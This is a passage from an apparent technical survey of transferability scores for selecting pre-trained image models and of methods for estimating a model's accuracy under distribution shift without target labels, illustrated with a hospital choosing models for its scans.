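Sampling makes the distance less accurate. In Zhan and Zeng's analysis, the bound on the sampling error can shrink as slowly as $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ examples with $d$ features. With the 512 features of ResNet-18, halving the bound could take $2^{512}$ times as many examples. Real features require fewer examples because they vary mostly in fewer directions. In the chest X-ray study, 64 directions accounted for about 98% of the variance of 1,024 features. Mehra and colleagues still list the difficulty of estimating this distance from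 few examples as a limitation of their method.

*How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025) warns that scores based on source data are unreliable when the source and target datasets differ greatly, such as when comparing all of ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, with a collection of car photographs. Most of the source images in that comparison have little to do with the target.

If a model's developers do not disclose its training data, the hospital can use a public collection of chest X-rays as a reference task. Mehra and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP on one digit dataset improved its transfer to related ones, and they expect a model that does well on public chest X-rays to do well on private ones. The faster version of their method needs only summary statistics of the features, so it can be used even if another hospital cannot share its scans.

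Even when the training data is secret, the hospital may want to know whether adding another labelled dataset to its own would help. With five such datasets there are 31 possible combinations, and some may lower performance. *RADAR* (Cadet, Nowak and Chin, 2026) ranks the combinations using only a pre-trained model's frozen features. The method follows an image from one layer of the network to the next and measures how much longer the path would be if it passed through the features of a second image. For example, if the direct path has length 2 and the detour has length 6, the relative excess is (6 − 2)/2 = 2.

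RADAR measures these detours, and the angles along them, for pairs of target images and for pairs with one image from each dataset. If the two sets of measurements have similar distributions, the method predicts that the extra data will help. Cadet and colleagues added one source dataset at a time, trained a small classifier on frozen features, and compared RADAR's rankings with the actual change in accuracy. RADAR gave the best rankings in six of ten combinations of model and data, but it was outside the top three in three others.

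## How well the scores match fine-tuned performance

To test a transferability score, researchers have to find the true ranking by fine-tuning every candidate model, which is the computation the score is meant to avoid. Most studies therefore cover only one or two dozen models and a few target datasets.

The ranking after fine-tuning is uncertain. In the breast ultrasound test by Claßen and colleagues, the best model led by four images out of 156, or about 2.6 percentage points, which is only as large as the standard error of an accuracy measured on that many images. Another 156 patients could easily have produced a different winner. The ranking also depends on the training sample. By AUROC, the model pre-trained on blood cells came third after fine-tuning on all 546 training images, but sixth and tenth after fine-tuning on two random samples of 5%, so no single ranking could match all three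 results.

The scores also vary with the sample. Claßen and colleagues computed seven scores for eight medical datasets, using five random samples of each size. On samples of 5% of the breast images (about 27), LogME ranked the blood-cell model first four times and last once, while LEEP ranked it last every time. The scores agreed poorly with fine-tuned performance on all eight datasets, whether measured by accuracy or AUROC, even when computed on the full training sets. All the models were ResNet-18 networks, so the scores had to distinguish models that differed only in their pre-training data.

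### How the set-up changes the winner

Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022), in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, measured how much the conflicting findings about the scores depend on the experimental setup. Across about 715,000 experiments, they varied the pool of models, the target dataset and the measure of agreement between scores and fine-tuned performance.

About 297,000 of these experiments concerned segmentation. Agostinelli and colleagues trained the same network on each of 17 datasets and used each dataset in turn as the target for the other 16 models. They formed every pool of 11 models and evaluated the scores with four measures: Pearson correlation, Kendall's tau, weighted tau, and the accuracy of the top-scored model divided by the best accuracy in the pool. The other 418,000 experiments concerned classification and used 19 network designs pre-trained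 on ImageNet, nine target datasets and every pool of 14 models.

The 715,000 experiments provide less evidence than 715,000 independent ones would, because they all reuse the same 443 combinations of model and target, and any two pools of 11 from the same 16 models share at least six. But the design isolates the effect of each choice. Agostinelli and colleagues ranked five scores in each experiment, changed one component, and computed Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings.

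| Component changed | Agreement in segmentation | Agreement in classification |
|---|---|---|
| Target dataset | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Measure of agreement | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Pool of models | 0.60 | 0.80 |

An agreement of 0.23 means that about 62% of the pairs of scores kept their order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Testing two scores on one or two segmentation datasets is therefore weak evidence of which will do better on a third.

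LogME was the best of the five scores in 56% of all segmentation experiments, and NLEEP in 4%. In classification, NLEEP won 73% of the experiments and LogME 17%. By weighted tau, NLEEP won 80% of the classification experiments and LogME 8%, but by the accuracy of the top-scored model, LogME won 53% and NLEEP 30%. That accuracy matters most to a hospital that can fine-tune only one model. A score can beat the other four and still rank the models poorly, so these win rates don't show how good the winner was.

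In a separate test, Agostinelli and colleagues kept the model fixed and ranked 100 target tasks, each made from a random selection of a dataset's classes. When the number of classes varied, a baseline that used only that number reached an average weighted tau of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for GBC, 0.88 for LEEP and -0.78 for LogME. When every task had half of the classes, which made the baseline useless, GBC fell to 0.54 and LEEP to 0.42, while LogME rose to 0.46. As in the original tests of LEEP, much of the apparent success of GBC and LEEP had come from the varying number of classes.

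### A fixed order that ignores the target data

Singh, Hess and Vanschoren looked for a similarly simple baseline for ranking models. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (SITE is short for source-independent transferability estimation) examines a set-up that many papers share, with 11 convolutional networks pre-trained on ImageNet (four ResNets, three DenseNets, GoogLeNet, Inception v3, MobileNet and MNASNet). The reference accuracies come from fine-tuning each network with 20 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then keeping the combination that did best on validation data.

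Their baseline always ranks the models in the same order, without using the target data. The order starts with ResNet-152, DenseNet-201, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-169, alternating between the two families from larger to smaller networks, and ends with MobileNet and MNASNet, which are designed for phones and similar devices. The table gives the weighted tau on six datasets: aircraft, two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), textures, food and pets.

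| | Fixed order | LogME | NLEEP | H-score | SFDA | TransRate | GBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.84 | 0.41 | -0.51 | 0.60 | -0.22 | 0.14 | -0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.51 | -0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Textures | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Food | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.30 | -0.05 | 0.10 |
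| Pets | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.17 | -0.15 |
| Mean | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Only the H-score on CIFAR-10 matched the fixed order. The fixed order does well because the same models perform best on nearly every dataset. ResNet-152 came first on eight of the ten datasets in the full benchmark, and the second-best model was always ResNet-152, DenseNet-201 or ResNet-101.

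Weighted tau adds to the effect because, with 11 models, the ten pairs that include the best model carry 40% of the total weight. A method that always ranked the best model first and the other ten at random would therefore average 0.40, not far below LogME's 0.57.

The figure of 0.91 probably overstates how well the fixed order works, because Singh, Hess and Vanschoren designed it to exploit a pattern already visible in these results. The scores may still be useful, and NLEEP's 0.84 on pets is a good result, but this benchmark cannot distinguish a score that measures how well a model suits the data from one that merely favours large networks. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren found similar hierarchies elsewhere, including in a comparison of vision transformers where the larger version came first on eight of 11 tasks.

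### When the candidates are close

A hospital already knows that a ResNet-152 usually beats a ResNet-50, so its difficult choice is among networks of about the same size. To imitate this choice, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren removed the two largest ResNets and the two largest DenseNets, one at a time. With all four gone, every score had a weighted tau below 0.6 on every dataset except textures and pets. For each score, removing a single model also lowered the weighted tau steeply on at least one dataset.

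Part of this drop is expected. Seven models form only 21 pairs, so the estimates are noisier, and models with similar accuracies are harder to rank by any method. The remaining pool was also an imperfect test, because it included both ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, although the paper describes it as having one model per family.

In *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition*, Singh, Li and Al Khalil (2025) tested models that identify which phase of an operation a video frame shows. They tested 15 models on recordings of oesophagus surgery and 12 on recordings of hysterectomies. Size was less of a factor in this pool, since eleven of the 15 models had between 23 and 32 million weights, and many differed mainly in whether they had been pre-trained on everyday images or on surgical video.

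LogME did very well, with a weighted tau of about 0.83 on both datasets. The H-score's weighted tau was 0.37 on the oesophagus videos but -0.20 on the hysterectomies, and TransRate's was about -0.19 on both. Singh and colleagues computed each score separately for subsets of the frames, such as individual operations, and averaged the results. Using LogME's highest value over the subsets instead of the average lowered its weighted tau to 0.75 and 0.70 on the two datasets.

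They then removed models, as in the photograph benchmark. On the oesophagus videos, LogME's weighted tau fell from 0.83 to 0.24 when they removed the three best models, and to -0.07 when they also removed the three worst. On the hysterectomies, removing only the best model reduced it to 0.36. LogME separated strong models from weak ones, but it could not rank models whose accuracies were within five to seven percentage points of each other.

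Someone choosing from the full pool could still have used LogME to avoid the weak models. But nobody knows beforehand whether a pool contains such clear differences. If all 20 of the hospital's candidates are good, the ranking may be close to random, although a wrong choice will then reduce performance only slightly.

Some newer methods try to distinguish more finely between models. *Active Transferability Estimation*, by Menta, Jandial and colleagues, computes existing scores only on difficult images, such as those whose features lie furthest from the average of their class. It does this because, on a dataset of cat and dog photographs, the differences between fine-tuned models came mostly from a subset of difficult images. The paper reports that this approach matches or beats the usual scores for classification, segmentation and language models.

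*LEAD* (2025) describes a score that estimates how fine-tuning will change a model's outputs, instead of judging only the model's starting point. The paper reports good results on 24 pre-trained models. However, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren list LEAD among the methods whose tests share models and datasets with the benchmark they criticise, so it too needs to be compared with a fixed ranking of models.

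### What a gap between scores means

Scores can rank models correctly without showing how much their accuracies differ. Suppose three models have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and fine-tuned accuracies of 70%, 88% and 89%. The ranking is correct, but the 0.1 gap in scores corresponds to 18 percentage points of accuracy and the 0.7 gap to only one. This matters to a hospital if the top-scored model is twice as slow as the second, because the hospital needs to know how much accuracy the slower model would add.

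Singh, Hess and Vanschoren tested whether larger differences in score go with larger differences in accuracy by correlating the two across all pairs of models. The correlation was weak for nearly all the scores. On the pet photographs, a difference of 0.09 in LogME corresponded to 2.5 percentage points of accuracy for some pairs and 0.5 points for others. On the aircraft photographs, higher NLEEP scores were even associated with lower accuracy. To learn how much accuracy a difference in score corresponds to on its own data, the hospital has to fine-tune at least a few of the models.

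### Twenty-three models for 3D scans

The October 2026 benchmark by Tang and colleagues addresses several of these objections. Its 23 candidates are 11 convolutional networks and 12 transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Two of the candidates start from random weights. Of the 14 tasks, nine are segmentation, two are classification, and three involve predicting a number, such as age or survival time. The reference for each model and task is an average over three splits of the data. No model reached the top three on more than four of the nine segmentation tasks.

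The older scores mostly failed to predict fine-tuned performance. On four segmentation tasks, the average Kendall's tau was -0.11 for LogME, -0.10 for the H-score and -0.19 for GBC. A simplified version of CC-FV, the earlier score for medical segmentation, reached 0.45. On the five classification and regression tasks, LogME reached 0.05, or 0.11 when averaged over four layers of the network, while the H-score, NLEEP and GBC ranged from -0.02 to -0.19. Tang and colleagues divided ages and survival times into five groups for the scores that need classes.

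Their own method, InsightRank, compares the models two at a time. It uses a different statistic of the frozen features depending on the designs of the two models, and a model's final score is its number of wins minus its number of losses. For segmentation, the rules are:

- Between two convolutional networks, it prefers the one whose features more often place a voxel closest to the average of its own class.
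- Between two transformers, it prefers the one with smaller feature values.
- Between a convolutional network and a transformer, it prefers the one whose classes are less clearly separated.

The last rule decides 132 of the 253 comparisons, and it is odd because most scores reward separation. Tang and colleagues say they chose it empirically during development. For classification and regression, InsightRank compares pairs of transformers by whether patients with similar features have similar outcomes. It compares the other 187 pairs by how many directions the features vary in, without using the outcomes, so for a given set of scans it would rank each of these pairs the same way whatever the hospital wanted to predict.

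InsightRank's average tau was 0.431 over nine segmentation tasks. Tang and colleagues had kept four of these out of development: head and neck tumours, kidneys with their tumours, and two coronary artery tasks. The average on these four was 0.433, so there is no sign that the rules fit only the tasks used to write them.

The average tau of 0.352 for classification and regression is weaker evidence, because all five tasks were used to develop the rules. Even so, InsightRank's top three did not include the winner on any of them. Picking three of the 23 models at random for each task would also miss all five winners about half the time, so this result does not show that InsightRank is worse than chance at the top of the ranking, but it gives no reason to trust its top picks. On average, InsightRank's first choice fell short of the best model by 31% of the gap between the best and worst models.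 LogME's first choice fell short by 48%, or 40% with the four-layer average.

### How many models to fine-tune

For the hospital, regret matters more than tau. Tang and colleagues measured regret in Dice points, on a scale from 0 to 100, on the four segmentation tasks kept out of development. They also tried a fixed recommendation, which ranks the models by their average rank on the other five segmentation tasks. This is a fairer baseline than the fixed order for photographs because it uses no results from those four tasks.

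| Way of choosing | Kendall's tau | Tasks with the winner in the top three | Regret with one model | Regret with three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsightRank | 0.43 | 3 of 4 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| GBC | -0.19 | 2 of 4 | 3.75 | 1.12 |
| Fixed recommendation | 0.49 | 0 of 4 | 3.57 | 1.13 |
| CC-FV | 0.45 | 0 of 4 | 2.17 | 1.25 |
| LogME | -0.11 | 1 of 4 | 5.00 | 1.53 |
| H-score | -0.10 | 1 of 4 | 5.00 | 1.53 |
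| Random choice | 0 expected | 0.5 of 4 expected | not reported | 1.75 |

Tau is a poor guide to the quality of a shortlist, because a correlation over 23 models depends mostly on models that nobody would fine-tune. The fixed recommendation has the highest tau in the table, yet its top three never included the best model. GBC ranks the whole pool worse than chance, but its shortlist was about as good as the fixed recommendation's.

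InsightRank's average regret of 0.16 points comes entirely from one coronary task, where its regret was 0.64 points. On the other three tasks, its shortlist included the winner. These results call for some caution because the labels for both coronary tasks have problems. One set is still under review. In the other, 44 of 546 scan series had no outlines, and Tang and colleagues treated them as containing nothing to find. Across all nine segmentation tasks, the winner was in the top three four times, and the average regret was 0.24 points.

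Fine-tuning three models instead of one reduced the regret of the fixed recommendation from 3.57 points to 1.13 and that of LogME from 5.00 to 1.53. InsightRank had less room to improve. A longer shortlist therefore protects the hospital against a score that ranks models poorly, and a good score is most valuable when the hospital can fine-tune only one model.

On the seven timed tasks, extracting features from all 23 models and fine-tuning InsightRank's top three took 258 hours, 86% less than the 1,820 hours for fine-tuning all 23. Almost all of this saving comes from fine-tuning only three models, since fine-tuning any three would have taken about 87% less time than fine-tuning them all.

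Computing InsightRank added 1.8 hours per task for feature extraction, plus the arithmetic, which was not timed. Adding one more model to a random shortlist would have taken about 11 hours of fine-tuning and raised the shortlist's chance of including the best model from 13% to 17%. For segmentation, computing InsightRank therefore looks like a much better use of time than fine-tuning another random model. For classification and regression, there are no comparable figures for time or for the regret of a three-model shortlist.

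Three models may be too few when the pool is larger or the score is weaker. In *A Two-Phase Recall-and-Select Framework for Fast Model Selection*, Cui, Shi and colleagues (2024) counted how many models a shortlist needed to include the best one. They ranked 40 language models and 30 image models by LEEP multiplied by each model's average accuracy on earlier benchmark tasks. Five models were enough on five of eight target datasets. Two others needed ten, and a collection of medical images needed 15, half of the image models. They used ten in their later experiments.

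### Linear probes and partial training

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's frozen features. Its accuracy on validation data can serve as a transferability score that is easy to interpret. It also takes little extra time, because, as Renggli and colleagues point out, training one linear layer usually requires much less computation than passing the images through the network, a step the other scores also require.

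One study compared the probe with always choosing the model with the best ImageNet accuracy, on tasks with 800 training and 200 validation images each. In a pool of 16 specialist models, the probe did better on almost every task. Over all 46 models, the two approaches were about equally good overall, though each was clearly better on some tasks. The probe did rather poorly when the candidates were different designs all trained on ImageNet, as in the benchmark of 11 convolutional networks. Copying the label of the nearest training image, which needs no training, matched the probe on about half of the tasks and was slightly worse on the rest.

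Since the two approaches fail on different tasks, Renggli and colleagues combined them. Limited to fine-tuning two models, they chose the one with the best ImageNet accuracy and the one with the best probe score. Over the full pool, this was significantly better than fine-tuning the probe's top two. In a pool of smaller networks, it cut errors by 36% on a task that involved locating shapes in artificial images. The hospital could do the same by keeping one place on its shortlist for a model that has done well on its earlier tasks.

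*SHiFT* (2022), which presents a search engine for pre-trained models, notes that the probe can have fairly high regret but is still one of the most powerful search strategies known. A new score should therefore have to beat both the probe and a fixed order.

Partial training begins to fine-tune every candidate and drops the weak ones along the way. In successive halving, the hospital would train all 20 models for one pass through the data (an epoch), keep the better ten for a second epoch, then five, two and one. This takes 38 epochs instead of the 100 needed to train all 20 for five epochs. Unlike a score on frozen features, partial training measures how each model responds to fine-tuning, but it drops models that start slowly and would have ended up ahead.

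Renggli and colleagues tried stopping fine-tuning early and found no general advantage over the linear probe. The results depended heavily on the network's design and on how its developers had trained it. Cui and colleagues had more success by comparing a model's early progress with its own past training runs on benchmark datasets. They predict that the model will finish about as well as it did on the datasets where its validation accuracy after one epoch was similar. This often let them drop all but one of ten shortlisted models after the first epoch. In four tests, the selection took 14 to 16 epochs in total, compared with 40 or 50 for training all ten models in full.

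The full procedure, which shortlists models with LEEP and then partially trains them, was about five times as fast as fine-tuning every model and three times as fast as successive halving alone. It found the best model or one close to it. But it relies on a record of how every model did on every benchmark dataset, which took 960 training runs for the language models and 300 for the image models. Building that record makes sense for the operator of a model library, who can reuse it for every new task, but not for a hospital with a single task.

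*Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) also predicts final performance from partial training, but chooses the model and its training settings together. This avoids rejecting a good model only because its learning rate was wrong.

*ModelLens* (2026) points out that even one pass through each model takes too long in public collections with tens of thousands of models. Cui and colleagues reduce the work by grouping models that performed similarly on past tasks and computing LEEP for only one model in each group.

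### Checking a score before relying on it

Singh, Hess and Vanschoren end with a checklist for testing transferability scores. The candidate models should come from different families and have similar sizes, and none should be a plain improvement on another. The datasets should cover several fields and leave room for improvement, which rules out any where all models exceed 99%. Different models should win on different datasets. Researchers should report how weighted tau changes when they leave out each model in turn and how score gaps correlate with accuracy gaps, and they should release their code.

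A hospital can use the list to judge a published result, but it also needs to know whether the score works on its own scans. If it has fine-tuned most of its candidates for an earlier task, it can run a small test there:

1. Compute the score on several random halves of the labelled scans. If a model moves from the top to the bottom of the ranking, as the blood-cell model did, the sample is too small for that score.
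2. Pick a shortlist of the length that the budget allows and measure its regret against the best model.
3. Do the same for a linear probe, for a fixed order based on other tasks, and for random shortlists.
4. Remove the best model and repeat the comparison, to see whether the result depended on one obvious winner.
5. Fine-tune the top two or three models again with other random seeds. If the regret is no larger than the differences between seeds, the choice among these models doesn't matter.

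One earlier task is weak evidence, because the results in Agostinelli and colleagues' experiments depended heavily on the target dataset. Still, if a score cannot beat a fixed ranking of models on the hospital's own scans, that is useful evidence that the score isn't worth the time it takes to compute. If the same model wins on every task the hospital has tried, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren advise asking whether the task needs transferability estimation at all.

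## Predicting target accuracy without target labels

All of these checks need labelled scans, as does the lemma that transferability is no harder to estimate than the errors on both domains. But a hospital that replaces its scanner may soon have thousands of new scans that nobody has read. It has its detector and the labelled scans from the old machine, and it wants to know how often the detector is wrong on the new ones.

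No method can predict target accuracy without target labels unless it makes further assumptions. In the earlier example, two hospitals have identical scans but opposite labels, so a detector with 90% accuracy at one would have 10% at the other. Any estimate made without target labels would be the same for both.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Let $p_T(y|x)$ be the probability of each label for a given target input. Even someone who knows the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly can work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if these distributions, plus any assumptions about how the domains differ, leave a single possible $p_T(y|x)$. If two remain possible, some classifier has a different accuracy under each. Estimating accuracy is therefore,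 in general, as hard as finding the best classifier for the target.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a list of plausible labels, which should contain the true label with a stated probability for every class. They construct two targets that cannot be told apart without target labels but need lists of different lengths. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, a rule that achieves the stated probability on both must return needlessly long lists for one of them.

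### Assumptions that restore an answer

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. For example, patients in the target domain may be older than those in the source, but a given scan is equally likely to show a tumour in both. Every kind of target scan must also occur in the source, because otherwise there are no source labels for it.

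Under label shift, the class frequencies change, but each class keeps its appearance. Tumours may become more common, while tumour scans and healthy scans each look the same as before. The detector then misses the same share of tumours and gives false alarms on the same share of healthy scans. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) uses this to write the target error, within any one group of people, as

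$$\epsilon_T = \pi\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}) + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of target scans with a tumour, TPR the share of tumours that the detector finds, and FPR the share of healthy scans that it flags. The labelled source scans give both rates. The unlabelled target scans give $\pi$, because the detector flags a share $\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}$ of them. At the screening clinic, the threshold of -0.1 had a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0. It flags 81% of the cancer centre's scans, so $\pi$ is 0.81/0.9, or 0.9, and the target error is 9%, which is correct. With more classes or a noisier detector, estimating the frequencies is harder, and methods for it are still improving. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), for instance, reports better estimates than the leading earlier method on handwritten digits and small photographs.

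A third possibility is to assume that no combination of scan and label is more than $c$ times as common in the target as in the source. The target error is then at most $c$ times the source error. If the source error is 5% and $c = 3$, the target error is at most 15%. This is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and unlabelled scans cannot confirm the value of $c$.

The same data can lead to very different estimates of target accuracy under different assumptions. Suppose 10% of source patients have a tumour, and a detector reports one whenever a scan has a shadow. Shadows appear in 90% of tumour scans and 10% of healthy ones, so the source error is 10%. The share of scans with a shadow is 18% in the source and 50% in the target.

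| | Under label shift | Under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Target scans with a tumour | 50% | 26% |
| Target scans with a shadow that have a tumour | 90% | 50% |
| Target error of the detector | 10% | 26% |

The unlabelled scans fit both columns equally well. If a radiologist read 20 of the scans that show a shadow, they would find about 18 tumours under label shift and about 10 under covariate shift, so this small sample would probably show which assumption is closer to the truth.

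In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) use the example of a music streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel to demonstrate the problem. Recorded activity falls if customers listen less or if a faulty database join fills in zeros for customers who are still active. They simulated both causes and tested two estimates of the F1-score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1. Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, while their optimal transport method assumes that the recorded features changed and the outcomes did not. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

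| Cause of the shift | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Faulty join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its own assumption held. When both causes were present, assuming that nothing had changed would have been better. Leest and colleagues therefore propose recording faults in the data pipeline so that engineers can reproduce them on labelled data.

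### Reweighting the source data

Importance weighting estimates the target error from the source mistakes, giving more weight to the kinds of scans that are more common in the target:

$$\epsilon_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\right]$$

In the example, scans with a shadow get a weight of 0.50/0.18, or 2.78, and the others get 0.50/0.82, or 0.61. The detector is wrong on the 9% of source scans that have a shadow but no tumour and the 1% that have a tumour but no shadow. The estimated target error is 0.09 × 2.78 + 0.01 × 0.61, or 26%, as in the covariate shift column.

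Real scans have many features, which makes the ratio hard to estimate. A common approach is to train a classifier to distinguish source from target inputs and turn its predicted probabilities into weights. The weights may still be very uneven. A few very large weights are a warning sign that the estimate relies heavily on a few labels. For example, if only ten of 10,000 source scans resemble half of the target scans, half of the estimate depends on those ten labels.

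Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, avoid estimating the full ratio. Their method, EPA, finds weights that make chosen statistics of the source data equal to those of the target, and keeps the weights as even as possible. The weight of source example $i$ is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{e^{\langle \xi,\,\Phi(x_i)\rangle}}{\sum_j e^{\langle \xi,\,\Phi(x_j)\rangle}}$$

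where $\Phi(x_i)$ lists the values of the statistics for that example, and a numerical search finds the numbers $\xi$. If the only statistic is whether a scan has a shadow, EPA gives the same answer as the calculation above.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on which statistics are matched. Inputs at -1 and 1 have the same average as inputs at -2 and 2, but a threshold at 1.5 splits only the second pair. Amoukou and colleagues prove that if the statistics can express every pattern of disagreement between two classifiers in the class, the estimate is off by at most the joint error, which is the smallest sum of errors that a single classifier can reach on the reweighted source and the target. Decision trees would need a statistic for every possible leaf, which is too many, so they instead divide each feature, and the model's own prediction, into ten bins and match the share of examples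 in each bin. With patient data, for example, this matches the share of patients in each age bin and in each blood pressure bin, but not necessarily the share of old patients with high blood pressure.

The tests of EPA used tables of personal, financial and health records. In 292 covariate shifts, each made by splitting a dataset on one feature, EPA's estimate of the model's loss was off by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on average, depending on how much the loss changed. The best earlier method, SEES-C, was off by 1.2 to 1.7 points and took about 100 times as long. EPA's advantage was larger when the class frequencies also changed, with errors of 3.1 to 6.4 points compared with 2.9 to 22.2. On US census records from other states and years, when the loss rose by 24 to 34 points, EPA was off by 5.5 points and the other methods by 16 to 19.

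EPA fails if the same records lead to different outcomes in the two domains, which makes the joint error large. The hospital can't detect this from unlabelled data. It can detect a different problem, which is that no weights can match the average age if the average target patient is 80 and no source patient is over 70. To test any reweighting method, the hospital can label some target scans that resemble the most heavily weighted source scans and check whether the detector's error is the same on both.

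### Confidence thresholds

Most detectors attach a probability, or confidence, to each prediction, and the simplest estimate of accuracy is the average of these probabilities. This estimate is correct if the detector is calibrated, meaning that predictions with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. But networks often stay confident when they make mistakes on new inputs, so average confidence tends to overestimate accuracy.

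Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works as follows:

1. Measure the detector's accuracy on labelled source scans that it was not trained on. Suppose it is 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of these source scans exceed.
3. Count the target scans above the same level. If 74% exceed it, the predicted target accuracy is 74%.

The estimate is correct if the number of wrong predictions above the threshold equals the number of right predictions below it. For example, of the predictions on 100 source scans, 85 might be above the threshold and right, five above and wrong, five below and right, and five below and wrong. Accuracy and the share above the threshold are then both 90%. Now suppose that 74 of the predictions on 100 target scans are above the threshold, but 14 of those are wrong and only four of the 26 below it are right. The estimate is 74%,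 but the true accuracy is 64%.

Detecting this imbalance requires labels for at least a few target scans. If a radiologist labelled 50 target scans above the threshold, they would find that the model got about nine wrong, compared with about three in 50 such source scans. Labelling some scans below the threshold would show whether the model makes enough correct low-confidence predictions to offset the extra mistakes.

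In the original tests, ATC's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on natural variants of ImageNet, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. When familiar classes contained unfamiliar kinds of object, such as new breeds in a class of dogs, ATC was off by 7 to 18 points and average confidence by 22 to 30.

Garg and colleagues also describe a simple case in which ATC is exact, given enough data. A classifier relies on one feature that always indicates the label and another that tends to accompany it, like the surgical ink around suspicious lesions. If only the link between the ink and the label changes, the threshold remains correct. If the values of the reliable feature also move closer to the class boundary, ATC overestimates accuracy.

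### Agreement between models

The generalized disagreement equality (GDE), a method from 2021, compares two models trained on the same source data with different random seeds. It estimates their error as the share of target scans on which they disagree.

With two labels, exactly one model is wrong whenever they disagree. The average error of the two models is therefore

$$\frac{D}{2} + B$$

where $D$ is the share of scans on which they disagree and $B$ the share on which both are wrong. GDE estimates the error as $D$, which is correct only if $B$ equals $D/2$. Suppose each model has 20% error. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 4% of scans and they disagree on 32%, so the estimate is too high. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree and the estimate is zero.

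Shared mistakes are the more serious risk. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models with the same design, training data and training procedure may fail on the same inputs after a shift. In Garg and colleagues' tests, GDE's estimates were off by 4.8 points on a natural variant of CIFAR-10, but by 17.9 on product reviews and 24.4 on handwritten digits.

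The formula implies that the hospital can find the models' average error by labelling only scans on which they agree. Suppose the models disagree on 10% of scans, and both are wrong on 20 of 100 labelled scans where they agree. The average error is 5% + 0.9 × 20%, or 23%, while GDE's estimate is 10%. To find the error of one particular model, the hospital must also label some scans on which they disagree.

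### A bound from the largest disagreement

A method whose estimates are accurate on average can still dangerously overstate a model's accuracy in a particular domain, such as one hospital. Rosenfeld and Garg found in 2023 that existing methods usually overstated accuracy, and by more when the true error was higher. They proposed computing an upper bound on the error instead.

Their method asks how high the detector's error would be if some other classifier, called a critic, gave the true labels. For a detector $h$ and a critic $h'$, the disagreement discrepancy is

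$$\Delta(h,h') = \Pr_T[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr_S[h(x)\neq h'(x)]$$

If the critic were the true labelling rule, this would be exactly the rise in the detector's error from source to target. The method trains a linear critic on the network's features to make the discrepancy as large as possible. It assumes that the critic it finds has at least as large a discrepancy as the true labels. With $m$ labelled source scans and $k$ unlabelled target scans, the target error is then, with probability at least $1-p$, at most

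$$\hat\epsilon_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(m+4k)\ln(1/p)}{2mk}}$$

where the hats mark values measured on the samples. Suppose the detector has 5% source error, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source scans and 17% of target scans. With 10,000 scans from each domain and 95% confidence, the last term is 2.7 points, so the bound is 22.7%.

This is tighter than the bound of Ben-David and colleagues because one classifier in each pair is always the hospital's own detector, whereas their bound considers every pair of classifiers in the class. Rosenfeld and Garg report that their bound held in practically every test, including some where accuracy fell by as much as 70%. However, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound. The theorem therefore doesn't reduce what one has to assume, but it makes the assumption easier to judge.

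The bound is more doubtful if the feature extractor was trained to make the domains look alike, as in DANN. A critic that uses only these features may be unable to disagree with the detector much more on the target than on the source, even if the detector's error has risen sharply. Labelling a random sample of target scans would test the bound directly. If the bound is 23%, 40 mistakes in 100 scans would refute it, while 10 would support it.

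### Matching predictions to known class frequencies

If a detector reports tumours in far more patients than before, either there are more tumours or it is making mistakes. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, assume that the class frequencies have not changed and attribute the difference to mistakes. Their error estimate, COT, is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by matching the detector's predicted probabilities on the target to labels that have the source frequencies. The distance between a prediction and a label is the largest difference in probability for any class, counting the label as 1 for its own class and 0 for the others.

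Suppose half of all source patients have a tumour. On ten target scans, the detector gives a tumour probability of 0.9 to eight and 0.1 to two. Average confidence is 90%, so its estimate of the error is 10%. COT has only five tumour labels to give out:

- Five of the eight high predictions get a tumour label, at a cost of 0.1 each.
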